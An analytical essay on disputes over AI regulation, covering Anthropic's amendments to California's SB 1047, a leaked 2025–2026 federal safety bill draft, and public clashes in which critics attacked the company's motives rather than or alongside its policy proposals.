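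Anthropic tried to change the bill. In a letter of 23 July to the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) agreed that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It didn't support the bill as written, but promised to do so if the legislature adopted all of Anthropic's proposed changes. The main change was to let companies decide what their safety plans contained. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the company's plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

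The company also wanted to abolish the new division, remove a duty on cloud providers to check their customers, narrow whistleblower protections, and extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

Critics could fault the main request without mentioning Anthropic's motives, because liability is a poor deterrent against disasters too large for the company to pay for, which were the kind the bill was about. Anthropic's best argument was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing their own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. State officials who had never trained a frontier model might well have required the wrong things.

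The legislature made some of the changes Anthropic had suggested. On 21 August, Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. He wrote that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this". He still worried that the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred. Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

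### Two memories of the same bill

Amodei described these events again on 7 December 2026, in a post answering a critic of Anthropic's lobbying. A Chinese translation appears in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He said Newsom was almost certain to veto the bill unless at least one large AI company became neutral, and that all the large companies hated it. He didn't count Anthropic, which had about 500 employees, as large. By his account, he spent hours a day for several weeks reading the bill, designing alternatives and asking other companies about their objections. He wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and says he nearly persuaded the industry to soften its opposition. He also phoned Newsom to repeat Anthropic's cautious support.

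Amodei says both sides attacked the company for this, and he compares one investor's threats to the mafia's. He thinks the safety advocates misread the politics and, by pushing too strong a bill, unintentionally helped the anti-regulation coalition that shaped the next two years.

Some of those advocates recall that Anthropic tried to weaken or kill the bill while taking credit for supporting it. They say its amendments would have sent the bill through additional committees, any of which could have stopped it. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, called this "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook". Other critics noted that dropping the checks on cloud customers would have suited Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic. They also complain that Anthropic won most of its changes but never formally endorsed the bill.

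The letters settle part of the disagreement. The July letter's subject line is "support if amended", while the August one gives only the bill's name, and Amodei never wrote in the August letter that Anthropic supported the bill. He later described that letter as cautious support, which is somewhat generous, although Newsom could easily have seen which way the company leaned. People also disagree about how much Anthropic won. Some advocates say the legislature refused only one of its requests outright, the longer reporting deadline, but Amodei wrote in August that the legislature hadn't addressed the cloud checks or the whistleblower rules either. Anyone can resolve this by comparing versions of the bill.

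The letters can't show whether Anthropic wanted the bill to fail, because an amendment that makes a bill easier to pass may also give its opponents another chance to stop it. The veto doesn't help much either, because it fits both Amodei's view that the bill would fail without more support from industry and the advocates' view that weakening the bill gained nothing.

The August letter helps to explain Anthropic's later change of position, because Amodei wrote in it that detailed safety requirements might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry knew more about which practices worked. In June 2026, a little under two years later, he proposed compulsory testing and a power to block releases. But when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it was less favorable to SB 1047 than he had been in 2024, and praised the new bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates"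 of the old one.

None of this shows whether SB 1047 would have been a good law, but the amendment on reporting deadlines is still worth debating. For most incidents, California and Illinois have since adopted the 15-day deadline that Anthropic asked for, while New York chose 72 hours. It is unclear whether Anthropic influenced this. Anthropic argued that a short deadline distracts the people dealing with the emergency. But a first report can be a few sentences long, and the attack on Hugging Face developed within days, so two weeks is a long time to leave other possible victims without a warning.

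### The bill that leaked in October 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes when the draft would let the government stop the release or use of a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

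Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill from July.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Who checks the companies?** | Evaluators who certify themselves; the developer may pay them | Verifiers with a licence |
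| **Who can stop a model?** | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to | The Secretary of Commerce, whose order the developer can then contest |
| **What happens to state laws on frontier AI?** | The federal law overrides them, and states also can't suspend a model because of catastrophic risk | The federal law overrides them |

The preemption clause would have overridden the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, including their rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not state laws on child safety and civil rights. The extra ban on state suspensions might have defeated requests like Florida's for a court order against new OpenAI models.

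Anthropic at first defended the draft. A spokesperson said the draft represented the company's published framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days, Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, published a longer defence, which Mowshowitz quotes point by point.

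Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He wrote that Congress should override state safety laws only narrowly, and only in return for a very strong national standard. He added that some members would vote only for a bill that limited regulation somewhere. But he accepted that the wording needed work, and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

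### Objections to the text

Several critics identified faults that lawmakers could correct without forming an opinion of Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that evaluators without licences would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would hurt its developer, its users and the public. The draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim added that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules as AI improved. He also said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

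Mowshowitz objects mainly to the order of events. He wants the government to be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it in court, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Cimino answered that halting a model is a substantial power and that courts should guard against its abuse.

A rough calculation shows when each approach is better. Suppose the government tries to block ten models, only one of which is dangerous, and a court takes ten days to decide each case. If officials block first, nine harmless models are unavailable for ten days each, which costs $9 billion at $100 million per model per day. If they wait for the court, the dangerous model stays in use for ten days, and a 1% chance of disaster each day adds up to nearly 10%. Blocking first is therefore better if the disaster would cost more than about $94 billion. Waiting is much better for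 a $1 billion disaster, the smallest that the draft covers, but much worse for a $1 trillion one.

A faster court would narrow the disagreement. Cimino compared the procedure he wanted to the one for urgent workplace hazards. Under federal workplace safety law, a judge can order an employer to remove an imminent danger without first hearing the employer's side, though the order lasts at most five days. A similar rule for AI would give Mowshowitz most of the speed he wants. But he argues that an evaluator chosen by the company may be the government's only source of information about the model, in which case officials might not know when to go to court.

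In his December post, Amodei defended court review on other grounds. He argued that an agency free to block whatever it likes doesn't need a disciplined process and may become lax, while one that has to justify itself to a judge is often stricter. This is possible, but he gave no examples, and the evidence from earlier cases is mixed. The Federal Aviation Administration had broad power over the 737 MAX and used it too leniently. But the Food and Drug Administration also decides whether products can be sold, and economists usually criticize it for approving them too slowly. An understaffed agency that has to win a difficult lawsuit to block anything may rarely try. Cimino conceded part of this when he said that the standard couldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power.

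Cimino defended the thresholds by pointing out that they came from a California law, SB 53. But SB 53 uses the figures to define the disasters that a company has to plan for, while Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could act. The figures also don't account for probability, so a model that was almost certain to cause $800 million in damage would fall below the threshold, while one with a modest chance of causing $2 billion might fall above it. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the figures.

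The technology writer Brian Merchant attacked the thresholds more fiercely in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), writing that they would let models carry the risk of killing dozens of people "without penalty" and would presumably protect Anthropic from liability. He seems to have misread them. The thresholds restrict the power to block a model, and Cimino says the draft would preserve liability under state common law, so a company whose model killed 40 people could still face ruinous lawsuits.

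Merchant has a stronger case when he says that none of the summer's incidents would have allowed the government to intervene. He could be wrong, because the draft's test is how much damage a model *might* do, and the attack on Hugging Face could have been evidence of a much greater danger. But Commerce would have had to convince a judge that a billion-dollar disaster was imminent, and an attack that did little damage would have been weak evidence of that.

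### Objections to the company

Merchant also calls the draft "remarkably self-serving". Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern for safety, and quotes Mowshowitz's view that the company fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. They may be right, because after its dispute with the Pentagon and the June order against Fable 5, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge to check the government's actions against it.

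But that would also be a good reason for the clause. Any developer could receive an order like June's, so the case for court review doesn't depend on which company received the first one. A critic who thinks the draft protected developers too much has to show where, as Calvin did with the one-sided instructions to the court. Lawyers also need to settle which powers the draft restricted. Stanciuc reports that it barred every other agency from suspending a model, while Cimino says it left export controls and other national security powers in place. If Cimino is right, the draft wouldn't have prevented a repeat of the June order, and the theory that Anthropic wrote it for protection is weaker.

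Mowshowitz objects that by circulating this draft as late as September, Anthropic showed Congress how little it would settle for. This criticism of the company does matter to lawmakers, although it isn't about the merits of any clause. Legislators tend to treat the most safety-minded company's position as the strictest realistic option, so a weak opening offer from Anthropic could lead to a weaker law. Hashim similarly fears that the draft could prevent stronger regulation later.

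In December, Amodei took responsibility for the draft. He said that Anthropic shouldn't have presented the language in what looked like a complete bill, and that the preemption clause was too broad. He also admitted that he had never read the draft, which he described as a quick attempt to turn the framework into legal language. If it had been a serious effort to pass a law, he said, he would have read every word twice, as he had with SB 1047. This makes it less likely that he planned the clause himself. But his staff had given congressional offices language that would override three states' safety laws, and his spokesperson had said Congress should act on it. Lawmakers who receive a draft from a company can't assume that its leaders have checked it, let alone that the public would be happy with it.

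### Public positions and private advocacy

Companies can also ask for regulation in public and resist it in private, and OpenAI is the best-known example. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license powerful AI models. The following month, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time*'s *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had asked European officials for lighter treatment. In September 2022, OpenAI had sent them a paper arguing that GPT-3, then its leading language model, wasn't high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't automatically classify general-purpose models as high-risk, and included several changes like those OpenAI had proposed.

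The contrast is less damning than it looks, because OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's testimony and about a much weaker model than the ones he wanted to license. The paper's argument was also reasonable, since a model that drafts both birthday cards and medical advice doesn't belong in a category designed for specific dangerous uses. The final Act put general-purpose models in a separate chapter, with the heaviest duties for the most powerful. The lobbying shows that a company's support for "regulation" means very little until we know which clauses it supports, but it doesn't show that Europe made the wrong choice. Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, then withdrew the remark within days.

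Critics have accused Anthropic of a similar gap for years, mostly citing anonymous officials. Nobody outside the meetings those officials describe can check their accounts. Amodei denies the accounts and says the company has advocated the same things everywhere. He says Anthropic contributed an earlier, stronger draft of SB 53, which the bill's authors had to weaken so that at least one other large company would stay neutral. He also says Anthropic then pushed for stronger bills in five other states and played a key part in the Illinois law.

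The leaked draft is better evidence than either side's recollections, because anyone can compare it with the framework that Anthropic published in June. The two are largely consistent on blocking, since the framework had listed a court order as one way to limit the government's power. The draft was weaker on evaluators because it let them certify themselves, while the framework had at least raised the idea of assigning them at random. The draft also went further on preemption, as Cimino and Amodei both acknowledged. Amodei may be right that this was a mistake rather than a strategy, but what Anthropic gave Congress in private on preemption differed from what it had told the public. If companies had to publish any bill text they send to legislators, people could make this comparison without waiting for a leak.

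Amodei's December post also contains a promise that outsiders can check. He wrote that Anthropic would support state and federal bills, or propose changes to them, depending on how well they matched the five principles in his second essay on pacing. On the same day, California legislators introduced two bills that Mowshowitz endorses in *RTFB* (2026). AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. SB 27 is much more aggressive. It would limit the share of computing power that companies can use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and make companies wait before using a new model to develop the next one. The wait is one of Amodei's own principles. If Anthropic supports that part of SB 27 and fights only over details, his account of the company's past becomes more believable. If it works to remove the wait, his critics will have a much better case than they had in October, but whether California should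 require a wait will still be an open question.

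## Do critics avoid the policy question? The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In three public disputes in 2025 and 2026, critics attacked Anthropic's motives, but they also gave reasons that would count against AI regulation no matter who had proposed it. Supporters of regulation often complain that their opponents attack the company's motives because they have no answer to its proposals, and these disputes suggest otherwise. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, attacked the company's warnings. In August 2026, he and the investor Gavin Baker argued with Dario Amodei about regulation. The third dispute followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026.

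| Dispute | What critics said about motives | What critics said about policy | What the replies addressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Sacks and Jack Clark, October 2025** | Anthropic spreads fear to capture regulators | State laws hurt startups and could help China win the AI race | The effect on startups, a federal standard and the company's politics |
| **Baker, Sacks and Amodei, August 2026** | Amodei wants Anthropic to dominate, and uses fear to get there | Testing would create queues, help China and centralise power | Capture and centralised power; Sacks raised queues and China afterwards |
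| **Coxon's resignation, September 2026** | Someone orchestrated it, or it was a publicity stunt | Companies can slow down by themselves, and nobody has proved the danger | Coxon's finances, then Amodei's plan for pacing |

### Sacks and Clark

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay in October 2025 on his optimism and fear about AI. On 14 October, Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

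The charge of fear-mongering is an attack on Anthropic's motives. According to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the core claim behind the charge is that talk of AI safety is merely a commercial tactic. If that were true, nobody would need to answer Clark's fears. But Sacks's post explained why Anthropic would express those fears without showing that they were unfounded, which is the mistake C. S. Lewis called Bulverism.

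The charge about startups is different, because people can check it. It doesn't fit California's SB 53 well, since that law exempts most startups from its heavier duties. Anthropic bears some responsibility for SB 53, as the only major laboratory to back it. But state legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills about AI in 2025, many on subjects such as deepfakes, and one company can't have been behind most of those. Sacks had a better case against state laws that exempt nobody, such as California's rule on disclosing training data.

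He made a fuller policy argument the same week. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that he warned of a "patchwork" of state laws that would stifle innovation, and of losing the AI race to China. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan mixed the two kinds of argument in one post, attacking an "AI safety industrial complex" and accusing it of using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Apart from the insult, the post raises a serious question about whether one state should set rules that companies will follow everywhere.

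Anthropic's replies addressed both kinds of charge. Clark wrote that working with startups had shaped the company's views on regulation and that Anthropic wanted a federal standard. A week later, Amodei published a statement pointing to the exemption for smaller companies in SB 53. This was a good answer to the charge of capture, because readers could look up the clause. But he also stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance and, as 404 Media describes, cited studies finding that the company's models weren't unusually biased politically. Those points answered critics who thought Anthropic was hostile to the administration, but were irrelevant to whether California's law was any good.

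The quarrel then became more personal. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture firm had invested in it. Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, endorsed the reply. Neither Hoffman's praise nor Sacks's insult gave Congress a reason to pass or reject a law.

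### Baker, Sacks and Amodei

In August 2026, Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that several people he trusted had told him Amodei had boasted that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called this "hubristic" and repeated his accusation of regulatory capture. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn.

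Baker's next step shows how hard it is to refute a charge about motives. In a post preserved by The Code, he thanked an Anthropic employee, Sholto Douglas, for "setting the record straight". But he said the larger issue was that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it because it matched Amodei's public messages. Anthropic could dispute the quotation without refuting the accusation, because Baker's claim was no longer about whether Amodei had said the words but about how he sounds, which no evidence could settle.

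Amodei's answer, posted on 15 August, was mostly about policy. He rejected the choice between concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation and distributing it widely. He wrote that critics of regulation underrate how much fair institutions can decentralise power. His example was a court, which may seem stuffy and elitist but protects vulnerable people better than a mob does. The comparison works only if the institution is fair, and the June order against Fable 5 had given Amodei reason to know this.

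He also said that the version of pacing Anthropic preferred would slow the very best models without constraining companies that were catching up. That is a commitment about what a rule should do, so readers can compare it with later proposals. His five principles of 30 November apply to companies at *or near* the frontier, which includes some of the companies he had said he wanted to spare.

Sacks replied with nine posts. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, he cited George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture and noted that Anthropic had hired several AI officials from the Biden administration. Those hires might help the company influence an agency, but they don't show that its proposals are bad. Sacks also noted that Amodei hadn't denied the supposed boast. But he also argued that an approval agency would create long queues, that China wouldn't accept the same limits, and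 that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". These are policy arguments, and the first two are serious objections to long compulsory delays.

Baker said the argument was already over because almost every major company except Anthropic had signed a letter supporting open models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had organised the letter. Baker's claim doesn't attack anyone's motives, but it isn't much of a policy argument either. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and many of the signatories would gain if those models spread. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's support for testing because of its interests should discount the letter for the same reason.

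The exchange was still more useful than the one in October 2025. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reported that Amodei conceded the industry hadn't yet kept its big promises to benefit the world, and that he called this the most accurate criticism of AI companies. Sacks had raised objections that Amodei could answer, and Amodei addressed the one about China in the essays on pacing he published that autumn.

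### The reaction to Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026). He resigned on 8 September, writing on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

Many people first asked about Coxon's motives. Two days later, *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026) raised the possibility of a publicity stunt. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation. Coxon had a good answer to the simplest version of this charge. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain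 by "juicing up" the company's value.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who runs his own AI venture, made a subtler accusation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", but argues that before Coxon joined either company he belonged to an organised movement worried about AI, and that this movement helped publicise his exit. Effective altruism, the movement in the title, tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a leading danger.

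If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about conditions inside the companies. Many readers took him for an engineer who became frightened by what he saw at work, but someone who already held the same view might have resigned whatever he saw. That doesn't make his claims false, and other insiders supported them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger still worked there and had little to gain by embarrassing his employer.

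The researcher Nathan Lambert separated the two questions more carefully in his newsletter, Interconnects. He thought the posts looked like part of a well-executed media campaign. People had asked for help in spreading them that morning, and another former insider, Daniel Kokotajlo, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. But Lambert said such requests were normal and didn't prove a conspiracy or an attempt at regulatory capture. He noted that no one involved knew how far the posts would spread. He also disputed the warning itself, on grounds that don't depend on whether a publicist helped Coxon. He argued that nobody has proved that AI's ability to speed up its own development will lead to the disasters these researchers forecast.

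Sacks also made a policy argument in September, when he told CBS News that AI developers were responsible for the safety of their own technology and that fear of AI was becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this question as exposing a bluff. The question is a fair challenge to the companies' sincerity, and Anthropic later delayed some of its work voluntarily. But it is incomplete as an argument against a law, because the companies' stated reason for wanting one is that rivals may not slow down with them.

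Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published his plan for pacing the frontier. The two men largely shared a view of the danger, so their remaining disagreement was about policy. Coxon thought the companies were gambling with people's lives, while Amodei wanted to keep building, but more slowly and under rules that bound everyone. This disagreement attracted less attention than the question of who had helped with the posts.

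### Distrusting the companies and still wanting rules

Some of the harshest critics of AI companies want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is necessary, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. His distrust of the companies leads him to ask who should write the rules, but he still wants rules. Sacks also distrusts Anthropic and reaches the opposite conclusion, so distrust of the company can't be what determines a critic's position on regulation.

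In June, The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* argued that Amodei wants "what all CEOs want: to write his own rules". The article supports this claim about his motives with a comparison to oil companies. Before the 2021 United Nations climate talks in Glasgow, a few European producers announced fairly plausible plans to scale back oil and gas, seemingly because they feared that governments would force them to. Governments never did, and most of the plans disappeared. Meanwhile, even the more climate-conscious companies kept lobbying against laws they disliked.

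If AI companies behave the same way, their voluntary promises will last only while a law seems likely. The comparison is therefore a good argument for binding rules, and against letting the companies draft them alone.

Hanley and Rao dismiss the companies' antitrust request but likewise offer their own plan for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Some critics in the effective altruism movement also distrust Anthropic for policy reasons. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the movement's online forum, includes the familiar complaint that the company weakens safety bills while claiming to support regulation. Whether or not that complaint is true, the people making it want stricter laws than Anthropic does.

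Critics on the right have also asked who writes the rules. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that "capture" is the wrong word because industry created the rules and has controlled them from the start. This is a real danger, but who writes a rule doesn't determine its effect, and Carney's description fits some rules much better than others. Anthropic wrote the bill that leaked in October 2026, whereas legislators wrote SB 1047 over the objections of most of the industry.

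Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* takes the suspicion further. Dean Ball, who worked in the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, had called in the *New York Times* for Congress to require audits of AI companies' safety claims. They wrote that the audits would come from "independent expert bodies overseen by the government". Dossier treats this sentence as "the whole game" and takes it as a sign that Anthropic was selling regulatory capture under a bipartisan label. But the sentence alone can't show that, because it doesn't specify who would choose and pay the auditors.

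The Washington Examiner is more moderate. It grants that discussing the best public policy is appropriate and asks only for a "modicum of skepticism" about someone with Amodei's financial stake. Such skepticism is reasonable, but his stake alone doesn't confirm the newspaper's prediction of capture.

### Who pays the people on each side

Supporters of regulation attack motives too, and Sacks is their usual target. Public Notice's *The tech industry will come to regret its embrace of Trump* cites a *New York Times* report that he had at least 449 stakes in AI-linked companies that his policies might help. Sacks disputed the newspaper's account. When he left his White House post in March 2026, the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that tracks business influence on government, warned people not to relax, because Trump had just made him co-chair of a council of science advisers.

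Sacks's investments matter more than an ordinary commentator's because he held public office. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws directed a wide range of officials to work with Sacks. Governments have conflict-of-interest rules because officials can make decisions that enrich themselves without persuading anyone. But people can judge Sacks's argument that testing would create queues on its merits, since his investments don't affect whether queues would form.

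Sacks has made the same kind of accusation against his opponents, whom he calls a "doomer industrial complex". A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) named Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as "by far" the largest donor to AI safety groups. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so the question of independence is legitimate. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. A funder accused of having the wrong aims cannot easily do more than describe them.

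The most detailed attack in the other direction was *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), which came after Coxon's resignation. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR. All nine became much more common immediately after the resignation.

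Johnston traces much of this activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. He names Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). He thinks the critics' accusation of a paid influence campaign applies to them as much as to the people they accuse.

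Johnston's evidence for overlapping interests is better than his evidence for coordination. Dozens of people who dislike AI regulation would have posted more that week without any organiser, because everyone was reacting to the same news. That is also the innocent explanation for much of the activity on Coxon's side. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and deserve scepticism too. He also found heavy posting from people with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. He founded the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, so he has a side in the debate, but readers can check his account of who funds whom.

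One of his nine criticisms, that existing liability law can take the place of regulation, is a policy argument, and Andreessen Horowitz's money doesn't weaken it.

Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. By February 2026 Meta had put $65 million into its own super PACs for state elections, according to the *New York Times*. That month Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

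These figures stop nine months before the midterm elections, so the final totals were probably much higher on both sides. They are also hard to compare, because Leading the Future's total combines many donors, while Anthropic's $20 million is one donor's gift to a group with other supporters. Even so, by early 2026 the declared money against strict rules was several times larger than Anthropic's contribution. Separately, in federal lobbying disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million, on all subjects, and Anthropic and OpenAI reported about $3 million each.

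The spending is evidence that both sides have a financial interest. If that were enough to discredit a position, Congress would have to reject both strict and light regulation.

Campaign spending can also shift the argument away from AI altogether. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. An affiliated group ran advertisements about his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. The advertisements did not cover when companies should report AI incidents, one of the main subjects of his law.

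### How common avoidance is

These disputes are not a random sample, so they can't show how often people avoid the policy question. They are probably more personal than the average argument about AI policy, because insults made them famous. Andreessen Horowitz's letter about SB 1047 and Khan's clause-by-clause analysis of OpenAI's blueprint were mainly about policy, and both had far smaller audiences. Someone who follows the debate on social media will therefore tend to overestimate how often people avoid the question.

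Johnston's 10,000 tweets can't show how often critics avoid the policy question either. He searched for posts that promoted a particular hostile narrative, so his collection probably leaves out many critics who objected to a bill without mentioning anyone's motives. A fair count would start with every public comment on one proposal, such as the FRONTIER Act, and have two people independently record whether each comment gave a reason for or against the rule itself. Comments that gave such a reason and also discussed motives would need their own category, because most of Sacks's posts would belong there.

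The claim that critics avoid the policy question is wrong about Sacks, the most prominent critic in these three disputes. He gave policy reasons in October 2025, August 2026 and September 2026, and some of them were good. It is more accurate to say that he and his allies argued about the drawbacks of regulation, such as queues, a patchwork of laws and a Chinese lead, but often turned to motives when the subject was the danger from AI. They described the warnings as fear-mongering, a panic or an orchestrated campaign, and Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Lambert was an exception, because he challenged the evidence about self-improving AI. Alexander has shown that many people without a stake in AI companies share the fear, so a charge of profiteering can't replace a challenge to the evidence.

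The administration's conduct shows why a company's motives are a weak reason to dismiss a danger. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how officials complained about fearmongering and pressed Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop safety bills, then revived the government review of new models that they had mocked under Biden. Anthropic still had a financial interest in regulation when the officials changed their minds, and nothing they had said about its motives could have helped them decide whether to do so.

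Supporters of regulation have the opposite weakness. They readily argue about the danger, but often answer objections about regulation's drawbacks by pointing to the objector's investments or donors. Johnston's report may be right about who promoted the backlash, but it does not show whether a 60-day wait would help China.

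## Why disputes turn from the policy to the company

Most of the research that could explain why both sides turn to motives is about other subjects, such as medicine, party politics and car insurance. Two recent experiments that did cover AI laws suggest that the public cares less about who proposes a rule than one would expect from the disputes of 2025 and 2026.

There are five main explanations, and more than one may be right. They lead to different predictions.

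| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| **Persuasion:** attacks on motives win people over | Speakers will prefer the accusations that work best |
| **Substitution:** people answer an easier question without noticing | Opinions of a rule will follow opinions of its sponsor, unless someone points this out |
| **Bias about opponents:** each side thinks the worst of the other's motives | Both sides will do it, especially when they feel threatened |
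| **Shortcuts:** a company's position is a useful clue for busy people | People who know a bill well will rely on motives less |
| **Popularity:** opposing the rules openly is costly | Opponents of regulation will do it more than supporters |

### Why an accusation about money persuades

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Ralph Barnes, Heather Johnston and colleagues compared attacks on scientists with attacks on their evidence. They gave 439 American students a list of scientific claims, each from a named researcher. The list included twelve test claims, and each student saw six of these alone and six with an extra sentence attacking the study, the scientist or both.

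In one claim, a "Dr. Martinez" said that a chemical in a foot powder lowered the risk of some cancers. Some students read that his study had no control group, and others read that the powder's manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for more than eight years. All the students then rated the claim on a six-point scale, and the researchers measured how much each criticism lowered the rating. They repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states.

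| Attack | Points lost, students | Points lost, adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The study had a serious flaw** | 0.63 (*d* = 0.44) | 0.57 (*d* = 0.39) |
| **The scientist faked data in this study** | 0.70 (*d* = 0.51) | 0.67 (*d* = 0.50) |
| **The scientist faked data in an earlier study** | 0.79 (*d* = 0.58) | 0.93 (*d* = 0.65) |
| **The scientist had a conflict of interest** | 0.59 (*d* = 0.41) | 0.83 (*d* = 0.58) |
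| **The scientist's university had low standards** | 0.07 (*d* = 0.05) | 0.07 (*d* = 0.06) |
| **Colleagues thought the scientist sloppy** | 0.15 (*d* = 0.11) | 0.12 (*d* = 0.08) |

The figure *d* is the average shift divided by how much the shifts varied. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The first four attacks had effects too similar to tell apart reliably, and the last two had no reliable effect.

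Contrary to what Barnes and colleagues expected, criticizing the evidence did no more damage than an accusation about money, and attacking both the data and the scientist worked only about as well as criticizing the data alone. They suggest that a second attack adds little once the first has destroyed people's trust.

The accusations in the AI disputes fit these results fairly well. Critics said that Anthropic spread fear for profit, that Amodei wanted to dominate the industry and that Coxon's resignation was a stunt. They said much less about whether these people were good at their jobs. An accusation about money is also shorter than an explanation of why a bill's audit clause is weak.

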